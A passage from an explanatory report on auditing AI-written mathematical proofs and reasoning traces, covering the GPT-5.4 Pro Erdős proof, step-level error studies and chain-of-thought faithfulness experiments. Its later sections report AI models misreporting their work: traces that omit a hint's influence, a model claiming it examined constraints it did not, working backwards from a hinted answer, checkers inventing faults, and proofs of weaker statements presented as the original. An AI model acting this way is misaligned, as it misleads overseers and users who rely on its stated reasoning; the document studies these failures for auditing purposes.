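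Lichtman added that he had long wanted to follow the k largest primes, but this led to an optimisation problem with a k-dimensional integral that looked very complicated. He had also shown earlier that the conjecture becomes false, again by a factor of e^γ, for a larger class of sets defined using only the largest prime factor. So at least one expert knew that the usual approach had a limit and had thought about how to get past it. Tao's other suggestion to Scientific American, that there had been "some kind of mental block", looks too simple, because Lichtman's difficulty was that he tried to extend the old method when a different one was easier.

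### What the summary of the trace left out

Tao wanted to see the model's trace to find out whether it had tried many other chains before finding the one that worked. He had noticed that very similar chains lead to weights with awkward extra factors, which would have spoiled the proof, so the model seemed "lucky" to have found the right one.

Price's chat included ChatGPT's summary of the trace, which one reader put at 55 pages. Tao found that the model had thought of using random chains early on, then abandoned the idea halfway through and tried quite different approaches, including a search for counterexamples. It later returned to random chains, but with weights closer to the old ones. The summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function Λ, so readers learned about the crucial step from the answer, and the summary contains no clue about where it came from.

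Another contributor asked the model, in the same chat, to audit its own solution. Tao called the result somewhat helpful but inconclusive at the most critical points. He wanted to know when the model first thought of using Λ and why it kept that idea when it dropped so many others. The audit can't settle either question, because the model wrote it after finding the proof and may have worked out a plausible account from the finished argument.

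A contributor who tried to reconstruct the proof with a related model suggested a simpler origin for the idea. The calculations become much easier if the weights of a number's divisors add up to its logarithm, and Λ is the only function with that property. This is a good explanation of how someone could find the idea, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 Pro did so.

Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was "quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to understand it. Once experts had understood it, Alexeev and colleagues used random chains to settle several other conjectures and to give a shorter proof of the theorem Lichtman had proved in his doctoral thesis. These results make the method a strong example of an overlooked pattern. Nature reports that Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that players had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". He based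 the comparison on the proof and his own knowledge of the field.

### Reading many runs on one problem

Tao also worried about survivor bias, because people had tried models on Erdős's problems thousands of times and mostly reported the successes. If the summary showed no coherent strategy, perhaps there wasn't one, and this attempt, out of many, had happened to work. He suggested running the same model on the same problem again, with a promise to report every result.

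The organisation Arb Research shared with him ten further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, in which the model was asked not to search the internet. Eight claimed a proof. Almost all of them used a random chain, but none highlighted the von Mangoldt chain from Price's run. Of the two runs without a proof, one took 65 minutes and the other stopped after two, possibly because of a fault.

These runs showed that the model did not need a rare stroke of luck to prove the conjecture, because several versions of the idea work. The summary of a single trace couldn't have shown this. Specialists had missed the general approach of choosing a good random chain, and Λ was one way to carry it out. Some of the new proofs build their chains with random clocks attached to the prime factors. Tao later found that a process implicit in several of them moves from number to number with the same probabilities as the von Mangoldt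 chain.

Another set of repeated runs was less impressive. Bartosz Naskręcki, who mapped the Riemann proof, had written a FrontierMath problem to defeat current models. According to Garry's List, Epoch ran GPT-5.4 on it eleven times, and Naskręcki analysed all the runs. In the first ten, the model tried slightly different approaches and missed the crucial insight. In the last, it solved the problem "smoothly, methodically". A reader who saw only that run would probably think the model had a reliable method for such problems.

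### Selection and hindsight

Most published cases have the same weakness as that single successful run. Price posted his chat because the proof looked right, and OpenAI released the unit distance trace because the model had disproved the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood warned about that result that the public doesn't see how often models claim a proof that turns out to be wrong, and her warning applies to all of these cases. In early 2026 The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only 1–2% had succeeded. Current models may succeed much more often, but for the models of that time, published successes were a tiny fraction of the attempts a reader would need to see.

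Suppose 15 of 1,000 attempts succeed. In 600 of the attempts, including 9 of the successes, the model spends a long time looking for a counterexample. Someone who reads only the successful traces will find this habit in 9 out of 15 and may conclude that it helps. They would need the failed traces to see that the habit makes no difference, because the success rate is 1.5% both with it (9 out of 600) and without it (6 out of 400).

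Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark lets a model try each problem only once and caps the try at $300 and 72 hours of work, so nobody can quietly repeat a run until it succeeds. By 29 October 2026, people or models had solved 17 of the problems. Epoch links to transcripts of its models' successful attempts where these are public, including the reasoning and the code they ran. Comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts would also require transcripts of the unsuccessful ones.

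None of these cases had a comparison group either. Measuring what a trace adds would require one group of mathematicians to study only the answer while a similar group also read the working. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether Knuth would have understood Claude's rule less well if he had not seen the log.

Hindsight makes matters worse, because a successful approach looks natural once people know it works. Tao describes the use of random chains for primitive sets as "in retrospect" very natural, yet nobody had used them explicitly in the 91 years since Erdős's first paper on the subject. The ten repeated runs are better evidence than people's sense of what was obvious, since the model had to find a proof each time without seeing the earlier one. They show that the approach was within easy reach of GPT-5.4 Pro. They don't show whether it was within easy reach of number theorists,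 and the specialists had already seen the proof by the time anyone thought to ask.

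## Whether checking the steps finds errors that checking the answer misses

Case studies can't show how often a right answer is reached through wrong steps, especially when people mostly publish the successes. To measure that, researchers score the steps of hundreds or thousands of solutions, whether or not anyone found them interesting.

### Right answers with wrong steps

The key quantity is the share of solutions with a correct final answer whose steps contain an error. Suppose a model attempts ten problems with these results:

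| | No error in the steps | Error in the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | 2 |

Someone who checks only the answers gives the model 8 out of 10. Two of those eight solutions contain an error in their steps, so the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning is 2/8, or 25%. This share excludes the two solutions with wrong answers, because checking the answer already catches them.

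The result also depends on what counts as an error. If one of the two flawed solutions makes an arithmetic slip and corrects it on the next line, counting only uncorrected errors halves the share to 12.5%. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a more lenient rule. It scores each step 1, 0.5 or 0 and counts a trace as flawed only if the average is below 0.8. A trace with two completely wrong steps and eight correct ones averages exactly 0.8, so it passes. That may be reasonable for comparing models, but it doesn't work for checking proofs, because two wrong steps make a proof invalid.

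### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Researchers first measured the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning while comparing two ways of training models. Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, and process supervision rewards it for individual steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried both on grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They improved on the previous best results, cutting the rate of wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7% and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

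Uesato and colleagues found that outcome supervision alone produced about as many correct answers as process supervision. But they needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback, to get the steps right. Comparing only final answers would have missed this difference.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They had people label about 800,000 steps as right, wrong or neutral, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The chosen solution had the correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. This shows that checking steps can help find the right answer, but the study didn't measure how many solutions with correct answers had faulty steps.

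Human labels are expensive, so developers often label a step automatically by having a model continue the solution from that point several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This can mislabel a wrong step as correct if the model later corrects the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to fix this by using a language model to check whether the rest of the solution corrects a flaw in the step. If it does, the step counts as wrong even though the final answer is right.

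Rewarding steps can also cause new problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared reward schemes on a very small model, with GPT-4o classifying the errors. Training on step rewards alone often produced long solutions that contradicted themselves, although each part looked plausible. Training on answers alone led to more mistakes in derivations and arithmetic, and a mixture of the two rewards produced the fewest serious errors. The result shows why good scores on individual steps don't guarantee a sound argument, though tests on such a small model provide little evidence about current frontier systems.

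### From answers to proofs

When the task is to write a proof, there may be no final answer to check. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues had expert graders mark models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% and every other model scored below 5%, although several of them did well in competitions with numerical answers.

Scores have risen quickly since then. IMO-ProofBench Advanced has 30 olympiad-style proof problems, and human experts grade the solutions. An early version of *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* lists 65.7% as the best result as of July 2025. The current version (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% for Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, and 95% with a newer base model.

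The faulty proofs of 2025 are still a useful guide to the kinds of mistake that a right answer can hide. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, collected 200 proof problems, from middle-school to undergraduate level, and gave them to models mostly released in 2025. The share of correct proofs ranged from 14% for OpenAI's o1 and an early version of DeepSeek-R1 to 59.5% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often each of ten error types occurred in the faulty proofs, averaged over the models.

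| Error type | What goes wrong | Share of faulty proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | An essential part is missing | 54% |
| Logic violation | A step breaks a rule of logic or algebra | 44% |
| Vague argument | "Obviously" or a picture replaces a reason | 32% |
| Hidden assumption | A theorem's conditions have no support | 28% |
| Invalid construction | An object doesn't exist or lacks a required property | 8% |
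| Over-generalisation | A few cases stand in for all of them | 7% |
| Boundary neglect | The proof fails at endpoints or other edge cases | 7% |
| Circular reasoning | The proof assumes its own conclusion | 5% |
| Transformation error | The proof is of a different or weaker statement | 3% |
| Wrong division | The cases overlap or leave something out | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one proof can have several errors. Over-generalisation, the mistake in the earlier example where a model tests n² + n + 41 for forty values and declares it always prime, was fairly rare. The common errors were missing parts, invalid steps and weak justifications. A careful reader can find these in the proof itself, but the trace might show whether the model worked out a missing part and left it out, or never worked it out.

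Telling models which errors to look for helped only a little. With the best of three such prompts, o4-mini went from 21% to 24.5% and the later version of DeepSeek-R1 from 37% to 37.5%.

A Gemini model graded the proofs, which could have favoured the Gemini models near the top of the ranking. But people checked a sample of 240 verdicts and mostly agreed with them (the correlation was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), and using GPT-5 as the judge instead gave very similar results.

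### What later audits of correct answers found

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) comes close to measuring how often correct answers hide faulty reasoning. Graders compared 2,100 traces with lists of the standard steps for each problem and gave up to 7 points for covering them. Of the 996 traces with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, but a trace could also score badly by using a valid method that skips the standard steps.

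Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used a program to check the steps instead. They trained a small model on logic puzzles, rewarding it only for choosing the right conclusion. Each puzzle gives facts, rules and four possible conclusions, exactly one of which follows. They then extracted every plain assertion, such as "Alice is a mammal", from 1,768 runs with correct answers, and used an automatic theorem prover to test whether each one followed from the puzzle.

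The model explicitly derived its answer in 96.5% of these runs, and in 89.4% the answer followed from assertions the model had already made. In the other 10.6%, the model may have reached the right answer without establishing it. Wang and colleagues consider this figure an upper bound because their test also fails valid arguments by elimination and arguments that skip steps. A model they trained on complete, correct proofs scored 97.7% on both measures.

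So this model's reasoning still had some value after training on answers alone, but that training allowed more unsupported answers than training on proofs did. The puzzles are artificial, and the same model might do worse on mathematics, where a program can't test each sentence as easily.

In the same audit, the number of correct runs that count as flawed depends heavily on the definition of an error. The runs contained 50.5 assertions on average, and 94.6% of these were true, which leaves about 2.7 per run that didn't follow from the puzzle. If these were spread at random, only about 6% of runs would have none. By the strictest definition, most correct runs might therefore count as flawed, even though the answer followed from earlier assertions in 89.4% of them.

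### Finding the first wrong step

Another way to test step-checking is to ask a model to find the first mistake in someone else's solution. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a benchmark for this, ProcessBench, in which the model gets a solution divided into numbered paragraphs. It must return the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if there is none.

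On a test of this kind, *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 recognised between 72.9% and 97.1% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 4.7% to 10.0% of the flawed ones. The benchmark combines the two rates using the harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low, so a model cannot score well by calling every solution correct. On grade-school problems, GPT-4's rates of 91.2% and 4.7% give a score of 8.9%, while an ordinary average would be about 48%.

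These results are surprisingly poor. When Zheng and colleagues introduced ProcessBench in 2024, they reported an average score of 87.9% for OpenAI's o1-mini, a much older model than GPT-5. The low scores may therefore reflect the prompts or settings more than GPT-5's ability.

Models can also judge a step correctly without having checked it properly. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to say which earlier equations justified each step of an algebraic proof. Some correctly recognised a step as valid but named the wrong equations. Only ten models answered for every step, and GPT-4o covered 200 of the 3,904 steps. Before relying on a model's verdict of "no errors found", it is worth confirming that the model looked at the whole proof.

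Finding an error is also not the same as fixing it. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a program that looks for inconsistent arithmetic in a trace and decides whether the model should try again. A new attempt may fix a wrong answer, but it may also spoil a right one. Call the probabilities of these R and D, and let p be the share of flagged traces that really have a wrong answer. The expected gain per retry is

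pR − (1 − p)D,

which is positive only if p is greater than D/(R + D). In the experiment R was 12.3%. If D were 4%, more than about 25% of the flags would have to be right for retries to help. Even a perfect detector would have raised accuracy by only about five percentage points, because most retries failed to repair the answer. This kind of check also can't catch a trace that misreads the question and then calculates correctly.

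### Should the checker see the trace?

The checker in DeepSeekMath-V2, a prover that checks its own work, reads the written proof but not the reasoning that came before it. Shao and colleagues found that a checker could learn to give a proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist, so they trained another model to test whether the reported faults were real. With a lot of computing power, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

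Google DeepMind's Aletheia runs a loop in which one part generates a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. Feng and colleagues designed it this way because they had noticed that a model can recognise flaws it missed while writing if they separate its final output from its thinking and prompt it well. They suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff, or that a long trace may make a wrong solution look more likely to be right.

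They didn't test these explanations. Aletheia did better than Google's Deep Think system when both used the same base model and similar computing power, but Aletheia also revises its solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the trace. Aletheia also gives up more often. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct.

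QED, another system for writing proofs, had similar problems. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model writing and checking a proof in the same session tends to accept its own argument. Using a separate session kept the context of the writing session out of the check, but the same model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. In the final design, the checker gets only the problem and the proof. It checks the proof's structure and citations first, then each step.

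In one test, QED's checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 decisions. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so the more structured checks may have reduced its bias towards its own work. But with only 17 accepted proofs, even if one in ten of the proofs that QED accepts were wrong, there would still be about a 17% chance that all of them were correct. The test also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

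In a more direct experiment, Tu, Ni and Bi asked models to judge the same answers with and without the trace (*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, 2026). The table shows the results for 500 grade-school mathematics problems. The answering model had got 94% of them right.

| Judge | Trace shown | Agrees with the answer key | Accepts a wrong answer | Rejects a right answer |
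|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 75.2% | 40% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 94.6% | 87% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 66.0% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 70.0% | 37% | 30% |

The last two columns are percentages of the wrong and right answers respectively, calculated from the published figures. When Qwen3-8B, the weaker judge, sees the trace, it accepts almost every answer and becomes much worse at finding errors. Its score still rises a lot, because accepting every answer in this set would score 94%. There were only about 30 wrong answers, so the smaller change for Claude could be chance.

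On general-knowledge questions, where most of the answers were wrong, the trace helped Claude, the stronger judge. Claude wrongly accepted 22.0% of all the answers without the trace and 5.8% with it. It also rejected more right answers with the trace, but its agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But even strong judges became too trusting when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the trace. Tu and colleagues suggest that its traces look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

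They also found that judges respond to how smoothly a trace reads. Adding four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of each trace reduced GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed. Putting the same sentences at the end reduced it only to 39.2%. In all these tests the judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so a model that works through the problem itself may be harder to mislead.

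A much shorter explanation can have a similar effect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers to questions involving images. On average, they rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. It made little difference whether the explanation was deliberately persuasive. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers after reading an explanation, so some models can use explanations well.

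Reference solutions and marking schemes can also help a checker. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 AI-written competition proofs from 0 to 7, then tested models as graders. OpenAI's o3 was off by 1.68 points on average when it graded without help, and by 0.96 when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme. GPT-4o, the weakest grader, also improved with a marking scheme but was still too generous.

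*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found that small models graded better without a marking scheme. With one, they tended to match parts of the proof to items in the scheme and give credit for wrong proofs that resembled the right one. A reasoning trace adds another risk, because it comes from the same model as the proof and may repeat the same mistake with more supporting detail.

Guo and colleagues' judge could see the model's thinking as well as its proof, and it still agreed well with human graders. So showing a checker the trace doesn't always spoil its judgement. A sensible compromise would be to have the checker record a verdict on the proof alone, then look in the trace for help with particular doubts. None of these studies tests that approach.

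*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) argues that plausible statements around a bad step in a proof can hide it from a checker. Its method has a model expand each step in full detail instead of looking for flaws in the whole proof. If the model can't expand a step, that step probably needs attention.

Asking several models is another option. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking what is wrong with it, and then reading it himself. He finds their objections useful but doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because the models' errors aren't independent.

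### Errors the model abandons and errors it keeps

A trace normally contains false starts, and many of them have no effect on the proof. Suppose a model has to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd n. It first guesses that n³ − n is always divisible by 48, then tries n = 3, gets 24 and drops the idea. The proof does not depend on that guess.

The model then factors n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and writes in its final proof that n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so their product is divisible by 8. This reason is inadequate, since 2 and 6 are both even and their product is 12. The conclusion is true because n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4. One of the three factors is also divisible by 3, which completes the proof. This error is in the proof itself, so a referee should ask for a correction. If the trace includes the fact that the even numbers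 are consecutive, it also contains the correction.

Ma and colleagues found that their automatic grader sometimes took marks off for early missteps that the solution later abandoned, even when the final proof was correct. An auditor can avoid this by starting from the conclusion and working back through the steps it depends on. Errors in other steps may still be evidence of how the model searched, but they don't invalidate the proof.

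A model can also abandon a correct idea. In the trace for the unit distance problem, the model assumed that the approach that eventually worked must have a flaw, so it dropped it. An auditor who counts only false statements would miss this kind of mistake, which affected how long the search took but not whether the proof was valid.

### When a formal proof makes this unnecessary

Once Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of the right statement, nobody needs to check the steps by reading them. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini wrote an informal proof of a result in mathematical physics and Claude used it as the plan for about 10,000 lines of Lean. The kernel could guarantee the result, which neither model could do.

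Formal checkers are also good at showing exactly where an argument fails, which is hard for models. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models wrote machine-checkable proofs that two programs behave the same way. The checker accepted 56.4% of their first attempts, and 79.7% after the models revised their proofs using its error messages. Of the 159 proofs that were well formed except for an invalid step, the models repaired 125. The checker also caught false claims that the models had accepted when judging on their own.

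*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* argues that formal checking is often impractical for research mathematics because libraries such as Mathlib don't cover enough of it. The Riemann proof weakens this objection, since most of its code built background theory that Mathlib lacked. But formalising a proof still takes effort, and the formal version may not follow the paper's argument, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

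Checking every step doesn't help if the proof is of the wrong statement, because every step can still be valid. An and colleagues saw models add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove a special case, and then present the result as the original theorem. QED therefore compares the statement in the proof with the original problem word by word before it checks the reasoning.

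## Experiments on whether a trace shows what produced the answer

A step in a trace can pass every check and still have had no effect on the answer. Reading the trace more carefully doesn't reveal this, so researchers change something in the question, the trace or the model's training and see what happens to the answer. Most of these experiments use problems with short answers and models much weaker than those that now prove research theorems.

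### Planting an answer in the question

The simplest experiment compares two versions of the same question:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor guessed 32".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of their traces mention the hint.

Barez and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned a hint in about 25% of the cases where it changed the answer. This acknowledgement rate was about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In most of these cases, a reader of the trace would not have known that the hint affected the answer.

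Hint tests can make traces look less faithful than they are. A model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes switch to the hinted answer by chance, and its trace then has no influence from the hint to acknowledge. How often traces acknowledge a hint also varies a lot between models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* used four language models to judge traces for graduate-level science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. By their judgments, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%.

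A trace can be incomplete even when its answer is correct. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured hidden influences on answers to competition mathematics problems. They had a language model list which earlier steps were enough to justify each later one. Then they compared how well the tested model could predict a step from those earlier steps alone and from the whole preceding text. If the rest of the text made a difference, the step depended on something the stated argument didn't need.

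Researchers tested the measure by giving Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, telling it that an expert agreed, and instructing it not to mention this information. The share of the final answer's dependence that fell outside the stated argument rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another. Across the models, this share was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, but it was not consistently related to whether the answer was right. The measure depends on the language model's list of supporting steps, so a mistake in the list could look like a hidden influence.

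### Leaps presented as proof

Ordinary mathematical work has no planted hints, so it matters whether traces also mislead without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", in which a model makes a clearly invalid leap to the right answer with no acknowledgement in the trace.

The researchers gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition, leaving out problems whose answers are easy to guess. They kept only the correct answers and had a language model pick out the steps that each stated argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether it made an obviously invalid deduction. The researchers read every flagged response.

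One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 14, and 14 is not four times a square. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the only check of n ≥ 2 in its text is that one failed example.

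Claude's response omits a short argument for each of two cases. If n is at least 3, the equation forces b to be even, then a, then c. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, and this can't continue forever with positive whole numbers. For n = 2, the same argument works with divisibility by 3.

The shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers had models retry those problems, 65% of the new attempts contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8% overall. The strongest models also recognised their own steps as illogical when shown them in a separate conversation. Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found shortcuts on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended.

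For all three developers in the study, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary one. Arcuschin and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds rather than precise estimates, because they had only a small sample of correct responses from each model.

Such a shortcut is less clear evidence of how the model got its answer. Claude may have guessed that n = 1 was the only possibility and written a conclusion to fit, or it may have done useful work that it left out. In either case, its claim to have examined the constraints is no evidence that it did. A referee would reject this proof without knowing which explanation is right.

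### Regenerating a step

Researchers can also test whether a step mattered by having the model write something else in its place. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose 10 mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because a step can't do much to change an answer that the model nearly always reaches. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

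They tested each sentence as follows:

1. Restart the model just after the sentence 100 times and record the answers.
2. Restart it just before the sentence 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence and continues from there.
3. From this second group, drop the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Measure how far the two sets of answers differ.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, which would make 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

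Suppose a sentence in the trace points out the leading zero, and 80 of the 100 runs that continue from it reach 19, while the other 20 answer 20. When the model restarts before the sentence, suppose 58 runs reach 19 and 42 answer 20. In 60 of these runs the model makes the same point in other words, and 48 of the 60 reach 19. That leaves 40 runs in which it writes something different, with 10 reaching 19 and 30 answering 20. The causal importance of the sentence is then

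0.25 × ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.20) ≈ 0.70.

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. Without the third step, the calculation would compare 58% with 80% and give only 0.13. The sentence would look unimportant because the model usually makes the same point anyway.

Du and colleagues use a simpler measure, the change in the probability of reaching the original answer. Here that is 80% − 58%, or 22 percentage points. Unlike the divergence, it shows whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it. But a step can score zero and still be necessary. If the model writes the same calculation every time it restarts, the probability doesn't change, even though the answer depends on that calculation.

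Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set out a plan or express doubt were more important on average than calculations and recalled facts. When they stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations had the largest effect. These results are compatible because a calculation may supply the number, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost inevitable. Someone studying how a search changed direction should therefore pay most attention to plans and doubts. One such sentence is the turning point that Arul Shankar identified in the unit distance trace, where the model supposes "optimistically" that a prime splits completely. Nobody has published a test of that sentence's importance.

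Du and colleagues tested whether the text of a trace shows which steps matter to the answer. They ran small Qwen models on 180 problems, restarting them 50 times at each step. In the smallest model's responses, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Language models did badly at picking out these steps, and training them for the task helped mainly on responses with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, but only 8–16% in responses with right ones. The text was least informative about which steps led to a right answer, which is what mathematicians usually want to know. The study didn't test human experts, who might do better.

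Du and colleagues also combined resampling with a hint test on 100 moral dilemmas. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the question included a suggested answer, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. It still wrote out its reasoning, but in most of these responses no step made much difference.

### Training on traces that make no sense

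If traces help a model because of what they mean, training on meaningless traces should make the model worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example included a trace from A*, a standard search algorithm that records every cell it considers. A program could therefore check every line of a model's trace.

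Models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still found a correct path. The researchers then swapped the traces between mazes, so that each described a search of the wrong maze. Models trained on the swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy but didn't consistently make the traces more valid. According to *Position* (2025), accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, so a consistent format may have mattered more than the content.

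Experiments on mathematics gave different results from those on mazes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine) and 21 salivary glands. The question is how many organs each marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14 organs per marsh.

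A trace could reach 14 by adding the number of manatees to the number of ilea, because there happen to be 21 manatees as well as 21 glands. The checker would reject this step as meaningless, even though the arithmetic and the answer would be right.

The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and were also tested on harder ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of training trace. For the shuffled traces, the researchers scrambled the words and numbers in the first part and left the rest intact. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

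| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Models trained on traces from other problems did slightly worse than models that wrote no trace, so the maze result doesn't carry over to these problems. The model trained on traces with the first 30% shuffled never wrote a valid trace, yet it solved about 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without traces. A trace can therefore help a model reach the answer even if a person can't follow it as an argument.

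The most relevant result for an auditor is that the model trained only on correct traces produced less reliable traces as the problems moved beyond its training, even though nobody had trained it to hide anything. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader would have had to compare them with the problem to see what was wrong.

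It would be rash to apply these percentages to research problems, even though those are also unlike anything in a model's training, because the models tested were tiny by current standards. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that they measured whether traces were valid, not whether they were faithful.

Another reason for caution about a trace that looks well planned is that the apparent planning may partly be a habit from training. The model trained on correct traces seemed to plan ahead, because it normally calculated only what the question required. In training, however, the question always concerned the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers asked about an earlier one, the model more often calculated later quantities that it didn't need. The share of correct answers with such extra steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more irrelevant information.

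### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity to see how it produced an answer, and compare that with the trace. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. Barez and colleagues describe how the model combined several processes, including a kind of lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". A rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough for this sum, because a total that is within 5 of 92 and ends in 5 must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

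This example is weaker evidence about traces than it may seem, because the model gave its description after answering. But it shows why mathematicians shouldn't put much weight on a model's later account of how it found a proof, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's audit of its own work on primitive sets.

A second example from the same study does concern a trace. The model had to solve a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a calculation in several steps that gave a cosine as 0.8 and ended in 4. The trace presented the cosine as a step towards the answer, but the internal evidence showed that the model had worked backwards from 4, choosing 0.8 because 4/5 = 0.8. A reader who calculated the cosine independently could find that 0.8 was wrong, but not why the model had chosen it.

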